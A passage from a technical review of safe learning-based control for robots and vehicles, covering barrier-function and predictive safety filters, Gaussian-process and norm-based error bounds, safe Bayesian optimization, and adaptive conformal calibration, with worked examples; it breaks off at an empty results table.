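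Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, try to prevent infeasibility by ensuring that the system can always predict the effect of at least one safe action. In their example, where one car follows another, that action is braking. Whenever uncertainty about the brakes reaches a critical level, the car tests them, even if the car in front is far away, so that the filter has the data it needs by the time braking becomes urgent. The method starts with an approximate model of the car, and they tested it only in simulation.

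### Exploring to restore a safe action

Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*, go further and assume neither a model of the dynamics nor a backup controller. While some action satisfies the worst-case barrier condition, their filter works normally. When none does, it switches from pessimism to optimism and picks the action with the highest plausible dh/dt:

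action = argmax_u ( predicted dh/dt + uncertainty )

Suppose h is 2 and α is 1, so dh/dt must be at least −2. The predicted dh/dt is −1 ± 3 for action A and −1.5 ± 1 for action B. Neither action is guaranteed to meet the limit, since the worst cases are −4 and −2.5. The algorithm tries A first because its best case is 2, compared with −0.5 for B. If the measured value for A is 1.5, the filter has a safe action again. If it is −3.5, the algorithm rules out A and tries B next. By then the robot has moved 3.5 cm closer to the wall, having approached it at 3.5 m/s for one 10-millisecond sampling interval.

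The guarantee is therefore a race between learning and the approach to the edge. If the algorithm needs N measurements, it has to take them before the system could possibly get there:

time between measurements = h / (fastest possible fall of h × N)

At 2 m from the wall with a top speed of 4 m/s, the robot needs at least half a second to reach it. Taking fifty measurements in that time would require one every 10 milliseconds, and taking a thousand would require one every half millisecond.

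Capone and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a safe action becomes available before the system reaches the edge. The proof has several conditions:

- The system starts strictly inside the set.
- The designer knows a function h that is a valid barrier for the real system, with some room to spare in every state.
- The designer also knows the maximum speed at which the state can change.
- The unknown dynamics suit the chosen kernel, with a known limit on their complexity.
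- The computer can take measurements and update the model fast enough.

The second condition is demanding for a system without a model. A designer can guess that braking will always widen the gap for a following car, but may find it hard to justify any h for an unfamiliar machine. Capone and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem can also require far too many measurements to be practical, so they chose the sampling rate in their experiments by hand.

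In the first simulation, a car had a target speed of 24 m/s and had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. The program started with ten measurements, which it used only to set up the kernels. The filter was often infeasible at first, but after about 6 seconds it could always find a safe action, and h stayed positive for the whole 100 seconds. In a second simulation, with a quadrotor, the filter could always find a safe action after 2 seconds. The quadrotor had two barriers, one for its height and one for its position, and alternated between them while exploring. The theorem covers only a single barrier, so it does not apply to this test.

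Both simulations allowed a measurement every hundredth of a millisecond, a thousand times as often as the filter in *Neural Barriers* computes an action. When Capone and colleagues ran 100 simulations of each system with slower sampling, failures occurred, though less often than when the system explored with random actions. They recommend putting particular effort into fast model updates when the sampling rate is limited.

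## How much can be learned without risking a violation?

Capone and colleagues let a system explore after it has run out of known safe actions, so it must learn enough to find one before it reaches the safety boundary. Planning methods avoid this time pressure by allowing an action only if a plan exists that would then bring the system to a known safe set under every model consistent with the data. This lets a learner experiment well outside that set. How much it can learn depends on what it knows at the start, and it may never discover some safe behaviour, however long it explores.

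### A plan that ends somewhere safe

In *model predictive control*, a computer uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions, executes only the first, and plans again from the new state. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, turn this into a safety filter. At every step, their *predictive safety filter* solves

minimize ‖u − u₀‖ over plans u₀, …, u_N₋₁, with x₀, …, x_N₋₁ in the constraint set and x_N in the terminal set

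where u is the learner's proposed action, N is the length of the plan (its *horizon*), and the x's are the states that the model predicts. The *terminal set* contains states for which engineers already have a safe controller. For the car, it could be every state in which the car stands still short of the wall. The filter is a kind of projection in which the plan does the looking ahead.

Suppose the car is moving at 9 m/s, 20 m from the wall, and receives one command per second. The learner proposes coasting. In the worst case, the car covers 9 m while coasting and another 9 m while braking, so it can still stop before the wall and the filter lets it coast. A second later the wall is 11 m away, and the learner proposes coasting again. This time the car could not stop before the wall if it coasted. The filter therefore picks the action closest to coasting that still allows the car to stop in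 time, which is to decelerate at about 3.3 m/s² over the next second.

If the model is exact and a first plan exists, the filter can always find a way back to the terminal set. After the system executes the first step of a plan, the remaining steps form a shorter plan that still ends in that set. So when the filter can't find a new full-length plan, it looks for a shorter one, which is certain to exist. If this happens at every step, the system reaches the terminal set and the known controller takes over.

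The filter plans from the current state alone, so it needs no grid. But a short horizon can make it very restrictive. If three-second plans must end at a standstill, the car can never exceed 13.5 m/s, even with a kilometre of clear road, because the weakest brakes within the error bound couldn't stop it from a higher speed within three seconds.

A larger terminal set removes this limit. Any state with a successful plan is safe, so a later plan could end there. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) give an iterative technique for enlarging the safe set of a linear system in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*.

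The terminal set normally has to be invariant, but Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* that a set of safe states may not be invariant. For example, a car moving towards the wall at 5 to 6 m/s is safe if the wall is at least 20 m away, but it can't stay in that set because it soon comes closer than 20 m. If every plan has to end in the set, the filter eventually can't find a valid plan, even though the car could still stop.

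Neural networks can approximate large invariant sets for complicated robots, but the result is rarely exactly invariant, so safety is no longer guaranteed. Lunardi and colleagues therefore require only that the system can return to the set within a limited number of steps after leaving it. In some cases, a safe-abort manoeuvre also protects the robot when the planner fails. In simulations of a six-joint arm, their methods violated constraints less often than existing methods, with similar tracking and computing time.

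### Which model sets the limits?

The controller in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011) uses its learned model only to predict how well each candidate plan will perform. It checks each plan's safety using a fixed linear model with a fixed error bound.

To check a plan, the controller surrounds the fixed model's predicted path with a tube wide enough to contain every path the error could cause, and requires the whole tube to stay inside the constraint set. Feedback keeps the tube narrow. Suppose the error can push the system off course by up to 0.1 per step. Without feedback, the deviation could reach 2 after 20 steps. If feedback halves the deviation at every step, it never exceeds 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + …, or 0.2.

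Aswani and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the learned model out of the safety check. The model may describe the real system poorly, and if nothing limits the error in its corrections, using them makes the worst case worse. Suppose the car's braking error is at most 1.5 m/s², and the learned correction can also be up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. If the correction has the wrong sign, the corrected model could be off by 3 m/s².

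The system therefore stays within its constraints however bad the learned model is, as long as the fixed bound holds. If the system's motion provides enough information, the controller's behaviour converges to that of a planner that knows the true dynamics but faces the same restrictions, which never relax however much data the system collects.

The second objection weakens once the learned correction comes with a reliable error estimate of its own. Wabersich and Zeilinger use such a model in their filter. It lets a plan pass only through states and actions where the model's uncertainty is small enough, so new data open up new territory. The filter also tightens the constraints for later steps of the plan, to leave room for corrections:

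tightening at step i = ε · (1 − √ρⁱ) / (1 − √ρ)

Here ε reflects the size of the model error, and ρ describes how slowly feedback removes a deviation.

They tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) without going past 185 degrees. With ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the allowed range at the end of a 20-step plan was only 62% of its full width. The program updated the model after every 70-step episode. After eight episodes, or about 30 seconds, the pendulum reached upright without having violated a constraint, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. The same learner broke the limits when it ran without the filter.

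The proof behind this result shows only that, for any amount of tightening, some sufficiently small model error is tolerable. The team found the actual values by simulation. The proof also covers only one given model, so when an update changes the predictions, an old plan may no longer lead back under the new model. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model assumptions can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second planning problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

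A filter can also keep a system safe by stopping it. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulated a car whose learned policy proposed four manoeuvres, one for each of four parking spaces. In half of the 100 test runs, a wall blocked the side the policy preferred. With a filter that followed only the most likely manoeuvre, the car failed to reach a space in all 50 of those runs. With their own filter, which considers all four manoeuvres together, the car parked in 98 of the 100 runs with one-second plans and 99 with two-second plans, without a collision. However, the filter had an exact model, and the simulated car could stop within a tenth of a second, so it could always return to a safe state quickly.

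### What the learner has to know first

In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) state that safe learning can't begin without at least one control policy that is known to be safe. Their method assumes that the system's behaviour changes smoothly, but it doesn't need a model of the system. It runs a policy several times from the same starting conditions and estimates how likely the system is to stay safe and to end in a state from which it can be reset. Among the policies for which both are likely enough, it then tries the one with the most uncertain outcome.

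The method's safety requirement applies to each moment separately, not to a whole run. The method also needs resets, which are easy for a drone in a laboratory but not for a chemical reactor after an irreversible reaction.

For linear systems, Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, can determine exactly whether the starting knowledge is enough. They study

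next x = A·x

where x has n components and A is an unknown matrix. Engineers supply limits on A and a region in which the state must stay. The learner chooses a starting state, observes one step, and chooses again. It may use a starting state only if the next state would lie in the region for every matrix that fits the limits and the observations so far.

With one state variable, A is a number. Suppose the state must stay between 1 and 3, and A is known to lie between 1 and 3. Starting from 1 is then safe, and one observation reveals A. But if A could be as large as 4, even starting from 1 might lead to a state of 4. No safe experiment exists, so the learner can never determine A, even if its true value is 2.

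An observation shows what A does to the tested state and to every multiple of it, so in a system with n variables, observations in n independent directions determine the whole matrix. The algorithm therefore looks for a safe starting state that is not a linear combination of those already tested. If there is none, all the matrices still consistent with the observations give the same next state from every state that is safe to test, so no further safe experiment could tell them apart. The algorithm either recovers A from at most n one-step trajectories or proves that A cannot be learned safely. Every search is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

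Sometimes a learner succeeds only if it uses each result to choose the next experiment. In one example, two variables must both stay between 1 and 3. The diagonal entries of A lie between 1 and 2, and the others between 0 and 1. At first, (1, 1) is the only start known to be safe. If the system moves from there to (1, 2), the first row of A must be (1, 0), and the second row must add up to 2. That makes (2, 1) a safe start as well, and an observation from there determines the second row. A learner that had to fix all its experiments in advance could test only (1, 1), and would never learn the second row.

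Ahmadi and colleagues also ran the algorithm on 100 random systems with four variables, and it recovered the matrix after four trajectories every time. This outcome was certain in advance because the safety region surrounded zero, so very small starting states were always safe, and without noise the algorithm can learn as much from small starting states as from large ones.

In the tests, each starting state had a cost, and lower totals were better. Choosing experiments as data arrived gave an average total cost of −1.22, compared with −0.77 for choosing them in advance. No method could have averaged below −3.18, but that bound assumes knowledge of A, so the best a learner could achieve may be far above it.

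The one-step guarantee covers only the next state, which can be in the region even if the system is bound to leave it later. Ahmadi and colleagues also treat trajectories of unlimited length, for which a single trajectory is usually enough, but there they assume that every matrix within the initial limits is stable. In all these versions, someone has to place the system in each chosen starting state.

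### Exploring without knowing where a plan will lead

A drone in flight has to travel to an informative state using the dynamics it is trying to learn. The exploration guarantee for Lyapunov-certified regions assumes that the learner can reach every experiment. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes that assumption, and its method never resets the system.

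They use a Gaussian process to put an interval around the unknown dynamics in every state and for every action. A model is *plausible* if it lies within all the intervals computed so far. The learner may carry out a plan that meets two requirements:

- Under every plausible model, and with any noise within a known bound, the system stays in the constraint set and ends in a known safe set.
- Under at least one plausible model, the system passes through a state and action where the interval is at least as wide as a threshold ε_d.

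The first requirement is pessimistic and protects the system, while the second is optimistic because the real system may never reach the informative state. The learner gains information either way. Suppose one plausible model predicts that a racing car will reach an untested patch of road at 12 m/s. If it does, the car measures the patch. If it doesn't, the model was wrong at some point along the way, and the measurements from that point show the error.

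To turn this into a proof, the threshold has to be high enough:

ε_d = ε_c + L_w · D, with D = (ε_c + noise bound) · Σ (L + L_w)ᵏ, summed over k = 0, …, H − 1

ε_c is the interval width at which a measurement counts as informative, and H is the number of steps in the plan. L limits how fast the dynamics change from state to state, and L_w limits how fast the interval width does. D is the furthest the real path could stray from the predicted one if every interval along the real path were narrower than ε_c.

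With ε_c = 0.01, L = 1, L_w = 0.1, no noise and a plan of 10 steps, D is 0.16 and ε_d is 0.026. If the real path crossed only narrow intervals, it would pass within 0.16 of the informative state. At that point on the path, the interval would be at least 0.026 − 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.01 wide, so it would not be narrow. Every plan therefore yields at least one informative measurement.

With a plan of 31 steps, the length used in the experiments, ε_d rises to 0.19. The learner then has to aim at much more uncertain states to be sure of learning anything, and more uncertainty remains when it stops exploring. Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can grow exponentially with the length of the plan.

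An earlier method by Soloperto and co-workers aimed to gain information even in the worst case. Prajapat and colleagues point out that this works less well as uncertainty about the system grows, which is when the learner most needs data.

### Learning only what the task requires

Measuring everything that is safe to measure would waste time if the task needs only a small part of that data. A second algorithm, SageDynX, therefore decides when to stop exploring by comparing two estimates of the reward. The optimistic estimate is the highest reward possible under any plausible model, using any policy that might be safe. The pessimistic estimate is a reward that some policy is certain to earn while staying safe under every plausible model. If the two are close, more data can't improve the result by much, so the algorithm stops.

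Otherwise, the algorithm searches for an informative plan that also suits the task. The system follows this plan until it has made an informative measurement, and the algorithm then replans from the system's current state. The system can return to the safe set at any point, but it rarely has to.

New data only remove models from the plausible set, so a plan that was safe under every model in the set stays safe after an update. With the predictive safety filter, an update could invalidate the old plan. As in Berkenkamp and colleagues' work, this guarantee depends on every interval being correct.

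Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with a probability the user chooses, all of the following hold:

- The system satisfies its constraints at every step, during and after learning.
- Exploration ends after a finite number of rounds.
- The final policy earns close to the best reward available to a safe policy, over a planning horizon of fixed length.

The probability applies to the whole run rather than to each step. The user also chooses how close to the best reward the policy must come, although noise limits how small that tolerance can be. The theorem requires a known safe set within which the learner can steer the system to any state, and a fairly accurate model inside that set. It also requires a known limit on the complexity of the dynamics, as measured with the chosen kernel.

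The bound on the number of rounds n comes from an information budget:

n / (βₙ · γₙ) ≤ C / ε_c²

Here γₙ is the most information that n rounds of measurements could provide, βₙ sets the width of the intervals, and C depends on the horizon and the noise. Every round includes at least one measurement where the interval is at least ε_c wide. For common kernels, βₙ · γₙ grows more slowly than n, so the left side keeps rising and eventually passes the limit.

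To see how much room for improvement is left, Prajapat and colleagues also derive a minimum that applies to any method. For a tolerance ε, d state variables and a kernel suited to very smooth functions, and leaving out constants, the numbers of measurements are

minimum for any method: (1/ε²) · (log 1/ε)^(d/2)

enough for SageDynX: (1/ε²) · (log 1/ε)^(2d)

Halving the tolerance therefore takes at least four times as many measurements. The paper describes the two bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, but with four state variables and a tolerance of 0.01, those factors are about 21 and 200,000. So the theory doesn't establish whether SageDynX is close to the best possible method or thousands of times slower.

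Rougher dynamics are harder for any method to learn. For a Matérn kernel, which allows less smooth functions, the factor in the minimum is (1/ε)^(d/ν), where ν measures smoothness. With ν = 2.5 and the same four variables and tolerance, this factor is about 1,600 instead of 21.

### Racing and drone flight in simulation

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on three simulated systems. A pendulum had to swing to a target angle without hitting a wall, a car had to follow a reference path around an elliptical track, and a drone had to trace a heart shape in a disturbing wind. Checking a plan against infinitely many plausible models is impossible, so the program drew a sample of them and required the plan to be safe for every model in the sample.

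| System | State variables | Measurements at the start | Sampled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 27 | 50 |
| Car | 4 | 64 | 15 |
| Drone | 6 | 256 | 15 |

The SageDynX experiments measured performance by how far each system strayed, in total, from the path of an ideal controller that knew the dynamics. On the car and drone tasks, averaged over ten random seeds, this total was about a tenth as large with SageDynX as with either a method that never updated its model or one that explored for a fixed period before starting the task (500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car). Neither the car nor the drone violated a constraint under SageDynX. Planning took 32 milliseconds on average for the car, about half of its 60-millisecond time step.

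The second alternative was certain to do badly on this measure because, by design, it explored for hundreds of steps without regard to the task. The comparison does show that exploring with the task in mind does much better on this measure than exploring first. Another method that also learns while performing the task would have provided a more demanding test.

The absence of violations is also weaker evidence for the theorem than it appears. A plan that would be unsafe under 5% of plausible models has a 46% chance of passing a check against 15 randomly sampled models. The theory adds a safety margin to account for this, which depends on the number of samples. In the experiments, the team left out the margin and instead adjusted the number of samples until it seemed large enough. The team also gave the car and drone programs the form of the equations, so the programs had to learn only the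 weights of 9 and 21 terms, respectively.

### Safe behaviour that stays out of reach

Suppose a toy car enters a vertical loop 40 cm across. At up to 2.0 m/s, it climbs partway up the side and rolls back. At 3.1 m/s or more, it completes the loop. At any speed in between, it falls off the track. A learner that starts with slow runs can safely work its way up to 2.0 m/s. If it can't infer much from its data about speeds far from those it has tried, it has to stop there, because slightly faster runs would make the car fall. It never discovers that 3.5 m/s is safe, however many slow runs it makes.

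The theorem of Prajapat and colleagues therefore covers only safe policies that are *connected* to ones already known to be safe, meaning that a known policy can be changed gradually into the new one with every policy along the way also safe. They argue that no algorithm can be expected to find other safe policies, since it would have to execute policies that might be unsafe. The guarantee of near-optimal reward is also limited to connected policies, so if completing the loop earns 100 points and rolling back earns 1, a learner that earns 1 point still satisfies the theorem.

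Safety margins can cut off more policies, because the theorem requires every policy along the way to keep a distance ε from the constraints. If a drone can reach the far side of a room only through a gate barely wider than itself, the guarantee may not cover the far side even though the drone would fit through. A smaller ε helps but requires more measurements, and noise limits how small it can be.

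The severity of the restriction depends on how far the model can extrapolate. Both requirements for a plan refer only to plausible models, so the learner may jump from 2.0 to 3.5 m/s if every plausible model predicts that the car will stay on the track. A Gaussian process with a short length scale can't support that prediction. A model that contains the laws of motion and lacks only the friction might, because the learner could estimate the friction from slow runs and then use the equations to predict the car's motion at higher speeds. If no such model is available, an engineer who already knows that 3.5 m/s is safe can give the learner that speed as a second starting point.

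## What must be true for the guarantees to hold?

Every guarantee described so far rests on several assumptions, and if one is false, the system can break a constraint even though the proof is correct. For example, if an engineer tells a learner that 3.5 m/s is a safe starting point, the proof assumes that this is true. The error bound is the hardest assumption to justify.

The constraint set has to match the real hazards. Fisac and colleagues assume that this set never changes, so if somebody parked a trailer in front of the wall, their supervisor would still measure the distance to the wall. The system also has to start inside the safe set. The proofs show that a system can stay there, but they don't cover a car that starts outside it, such as one 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s.

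The supervisor needs an accurate measurement of the state. In the quadrotor flights, a motion capture system provided this, but a drone outdoors has no such system. Even a small error can break the guarantee. If the car's speedometer reads 10 m/s when the true speed is 10.5 m/s, the supervisor brakes 11.1 m from the wall, and in the worst case the car hits it at 3.2 m/s. Engineers who know the largest possible sensor error can widen the margin to allow for it.

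The safe action has to be physically possible. Some barrier functions require more braking than the car can deliver. Reachability analysis accounts for the brakes' limits, but it relies on the engineer's figures for them, which may no longer hold when the brakes overheat and weaken.

The dynamics must not change unnoticed, as they did when the team switched on the fan. Fisac and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that the model error doesn't depend on the action. Worn brakes violate this assumption. If they have lost a fifth of their force, the error is zero while the car coasts and 1.2 m/s² under full braking, so hours of coasting would reveal no error. The proofs can be adapted to such errors, but the data would then have to include hard braking.

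Finally, the checks must be frequent enough. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) points out that a barrier filter keeps its full guarantee only if the computer solves the quadratic program infinitely fast. Suppose a cart has to stay between −1 and 1 m, the controller sets its speed, and h = 1 − x². At the centre, the slope of h is zero, so every speed satisfies the barrier condition and the filter would pass a command of 20 m/s. With continuous checks this is harmless because the filter restricts the speed as soon as the cart moves. But if the next check comes 0.1 seconds later, the cart is already at 2 m, outside the allowed range.

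*Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) treats the effect of holding a command between checks as another disturbance, so engineers can tighten the barrier condition to allow for it. Discrete-time barrier conditions are an alternative, but they usually make the optimization problem harder.

### 95% in each state is not 95% everywhere

A safety proof needs the 95% intervals of Fisac and colleagues to be right in many states at once. If the errors in 20 states were independent, the chance of this would be

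0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Correlation between neighbouring states raises this figure. If the 20 states were so close together that their errors were nearly identical, the intervals would all be right or wrong together, and the joint chance would be 95%. For a Gaussian process, the true figure lies between these extremes. It depends on the size of the region relative to the kernel's length scale, so a small room can behave like one or two independent states and a long road like hundreds.

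Wider intervals can restore the 95%. Whatever the correlation, the chance that at least one of 20 intervals is wrong is at most the sum of their individual chances, so it is enough if each is wrong only 0.25% of the time. This requires a half-width of 3.0 standard deviations instead of 1.96, or 4.6 for a grid of 10,000 states. But these intervals don't cover the states between grid points, and every time the program updates its model, the new intervals could be wrong.

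The 95% intervals may also be wrong for a particular quadrotor. A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as a random draw, and its intervals are correct for 95% of the functions that could be drawn. The quadrotor has one fixed error function, which may be among the other 5%.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested how often such intervals fail. They generated 100 functions and 10,000 noisy data sets for each, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and drew intervals of two standard deviations. On average, 27% of the data sets gave intervals that missed the true function somewhere. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, which suggests that the intervals almost never failed for some functions and failed most of the time for others. The test was hard because the measurements came from between 0 and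 1, while the check ran from −2 to 2.

### A limit on complexity

Theorists therefore use *uniform* bounds, which hold for a fixed function in every state and after every update, all with a single stated probability. For one unknown function, the bound that Prajapat and colleagues use is

|true value − mean(x)| ≤ β · standard deviation(x)

β = B + √( ln det(I + K/n²) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

Here δ is the accepted probability of failure, n is the standard deviation of the noise, I is the identity matrix, and K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured points. The square root allows for the noise and repeated updates.

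B is an upper limit on the function's *norm*, a measure of its complexity. The norm is large if the function takes large values or changes sharply over distances at which the kernel expects little change. For example, suppose the kernel gives every state a standard deviation of 1, and the error is +1 in one state and −1 in another. If the kernel's correlation between the two states is ρ, then

norm ≥ √( 2/(1 − ρ) )

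The norm is at least 2 if the correlation is 0.5, and at least 10 if the states are so close that the correlation is 0.98. If the data provide no information about a state, a B of 10 makes the interval there at least five times as wide as the usual two standard deviations.

Someone must supply B before the first experiment. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) explains that theorists make this assumption because it lets them estimate how data affect the worst-case model error. Such an estimate is impossible in general, but possible if the function belongs to the class that the kernel defines and its norm has a known bound.

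Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody can currently derive the limit B on the norm from realistic engineering knowledge. They study *safe Bayesian optimization*, in which a program tunes a controller by testing settings on the real machine, and every setting tested must score above a safety threshold. Mathematicians can describe the norm in several ways, for example as a kind of energy that penalizes rapid variation. But these descriptions don't provide a way to turn a fact such as "these brakes lose at most a quarter of their force" into a value for B. In practice, programmers have replaced β with a fixed number such as 2, 3 or 4, which gives up the guarantee.

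To see what happens when β is wrong, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt, a popular algorithm of this kind, 10,000 times on one simulated function. When they used the formula, they accepted a 1% chance of failure, or about 100 failed runs.

| How the program set β | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with the true norm | 0 |
| Formula with a norm of 2.5, which was too low | 1,338 |

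These rates come from a single function and may be very different for others. They show that a correct theorem offers little protection if the user puts in the wrong B. Choosing an enormous B doesn't solve the problem, because the intervals can become so wide that the program finds no new setting it is allowed to try. It is also unclear how large a cautious B would be. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a shorter paper for control engineers, concludes that as long as safety depends on B, nobody can ensure that algorithms like SafeOpt are safe in practice.

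Their alternative uses only a limit L on how fast the score can change with the settings, and a limit E on the measurement noise. The program may try a new setting if

measured score − E − L · distance to the measured setting ≥ safety threshold

If the measured score is 10, E is 1, L is 2 and the threshold is 5, the new algorithm may try any setting up to 2 units away. The Gaussian process only helps choose among the permitted settings, so a wrong kernel or norm can waste trials but can't make them unsafe. There is no proof that the algorithm explores enough, although it did well in simulations.

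L is easier to interpret than B, and engineers can sometimes derive it from physics or a detailed simulation. When they can't, L is about as hard to estimate as the norm, according to *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025).

### Estimating the limit from data

Measurements without noise give a lower limit on the norm, as in the example with two states, but not an upper limit, because the function could have a sharp spike between the measured points. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) still calls it an open problem to find a reliable upper limit that isn't too conservative. It mentions a practical workaround, multiplying the lower limit by a safety factor, but the data can't show whether the factor is large enough.

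Tokmak and colleagues generate 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements and take one of the largest norms as their estimate. As more data arrive, the random functions become more alike and the estimate gets tighter. With the settings in their experiments, the theorem gives 99% confidence that the estimate is high enough with probability at least 90%. *PACSBO* (2024), an earlier version of the idea, estimated the norm but did not prove that the resulting algorithm was safe.

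The estimate was too low for only two of 200 test functions. On a function with a norm of 5, the new algorithm found the best setting without an unsafe trial. SafeOpt made unsafe trials when it assumed a norm of 1, and failed to find the best setting in the available trials when it assumed 25. The team also tuned two settings of a controller that balanced a real pendulum. All 30 trials were safe, and the controller improved considerably.

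The theorem assumes that the norm of the real function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution that real functions come from, so their method replaces a guess about the norm with an assumption about which functions are typical. The 200 test functions also favoured the method, because the team built them from randomly placed kernel functions, much like the method's own random functions.

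Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, instead fit the function on finer and finer grids. The norm of the fit rises and gradually levels off, and for many common kernels the theory describes how. They fit the curve

norm² of the fit ≈ c − c′ · hᵇ

where h measures the largest gap between grid points, and take √c as the norm of the true function. A second version estimates an upper limit. They tested it on 16 combinations of function and kernel for which they knew the true norm. The paper describes the second version as always giving an upper bound, but its own results contain one exception, an estimate of 4.49873 for a norm of 4.49880. The error is tiny, and a small safety factor would have covered it.

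This accuracy required up to 513 noise-free measurements for functions of one variable and 6,561 for functions of two. The method also assumes that every measurement is safe. It suits an engineer who wants to replace a slow controller with a fast approximation, because a computer can query the slow controller as often as necessary. Wenzel and colleagues demonstrated this with a controller for a chemical reactor. A car with unknown brakes would have to make unsafe test runs to cover the whole grid, so the method is unsuitable there.

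Better formulas can also help. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compared three uniform bounds on a simulated safe-control task. A bound by Abbasi-Yadkori, whose work is also the source of the formula above, gave the lowest success rate. The paper's new bound did best when there were many measurements.

### When an update removes protection

Learning for safety can replace a correct bound with one that is too small, a risk that a fixed analysis doesn't carry. Suppose the true shortfall in the car's braking is 1.2 m/s², so the car needs 10.4 m to stop from 10 m/s. Under the original rule, with its bound of 1.5, the car starts braking 11.1 m from the wall and stops in time. If a few lucky test runs lead the program to reduce the bound to 0.5, the car starts braking at 9.1 m and hits the wall at 3.6 m/s.

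An enlarged safe set also lets the learner enter states where it has little or no data, so an error may have consequences before any measurement reveals it. The quadrotor's safe set after 10 seconds of flight was wrong in this way, and only the additional check kept the vehicle away from the floor.

The uniform bounds don't fully remove this risk. They assume a fixed kernel, whereas Fisac and colleagues choose its length scales again for every batch of data. Fiedler and colleagues warn that with the wrong length scale, the true function may not belong to the assumed class.

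But a fixed analysis can also be wrong. If the true braking shortfall is 2, the car hits the wall every time under the original rule, no matter how many runs show that the brakes are weak. An update that raised the bound to 2 would prevent these crashes.

An update that wrongly enlarges the safe set can destroy the machine, whereas wrongly shrinking the set usually just limits the learner's freedom somewhat. It therefore makes sense to shrink the set as soon as the data give cause for doubt, but to require much stronger evidence before enlarging it.

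### Calibrating on observed errors

Conformal prediction, which supplied the error bounds in *Neural Barriers*, offers a way around the complexity limit. Given N past errors and an accepted failure rate α, it bounds the next error by the past error with rank

(1 − α)·(N + 1), rounded up

counting from the smallest. With 19 past errors and an α of 5%, this is the largest of them. If all 20 errors, including the next one, could equally well have occurred in any order, each has the same 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. So the next error exceeds the bound at most 5% of the time. The argument works for any model, including a neural network, and needs no kernel or norm.

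The condition about the order is called *exchangeability*, and data from moving machines violate it. If a car makes 19 test runs on a dry road and then drives onto ice, the next error is much more likely to be the largest of the 20. The learner also causes similar changes whenever a new policy takes it to new states.

*Adaptive conformal inference* deals with this by adjusting the failure rate after every prediction:

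αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ·(α − errₜ)

where α is the target rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and errₜ is 1 if the last bound failed and 0 if it held. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each failure lowers αₜ by 0.04 and widens the next bounds, while each success raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one bound in five fails. If αₜ falls to zero, the bound becomes infinite, which can't fail. After T steps, the observed failure rate therefore differs from α by at most

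( max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ ) / (T·λ)

With α₁ = 0.2, this is 17 percentage points after 100 steps and about 3 after 600. No assumption about the order of the data is needed.

### An adaptive safety filter

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies this to a safety value function that a neural network has learned from camera images. The network predicts the safety value Q of a proposed action. One step later, the filter uses the new image to calculate an updated value R and records how much too high Q was. Adaptive conformal inference uses these errors to set a margin q. Roughly, the filter lets the task policy act when Q − q is above a small threshold, and otherwise switches to a learned backup policy. If Q is 1.0, the task policy keeps control when q is 0.7 but loses it when q is 1.2.

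The theorem bounds the long-run share of steps at which the next safety value is lower than the filter's bound allowed. With α = 0.2, this may happen at one step in five. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft because it limits the rate of these misjudgements but doesn't rule out a violation at any particular step. Misjudgements can also cluster. After a long reliable stretch, αₜ can reach 1, and the filter could then be wrong about 25 times in a row before the bound becomes infinite and forces a switch.

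The theorem also does not cover the true distance to an obstacle. It compares the network's predictions with the same network's later values, so an obstacle the network never recognizes causes no recorded error. The backup policy has no safety certificate either, because it is only the safest policy according to the learned value function.

In the first test, a simulated car had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. Runs lasted about 600 steps, and the figures below are averages over 16 runs. When conditions matched the training data, the learned value fell below the threshold at 1.2 steps per run with a fixed switching rule and at none with the adaptive rule. With random disturbances to both speed and steering, it fell below the threshold at 3.4 steps with the fixed rule and 2.4 with the adaptive rule. The filter also used the backup policy more often with the adaptive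 rule, so some of the improvement may have come from greater caution.

In the second test, a simulated car with more complex dynamics had to reach a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Steps with a negative learned safety value | Steps under the backup policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
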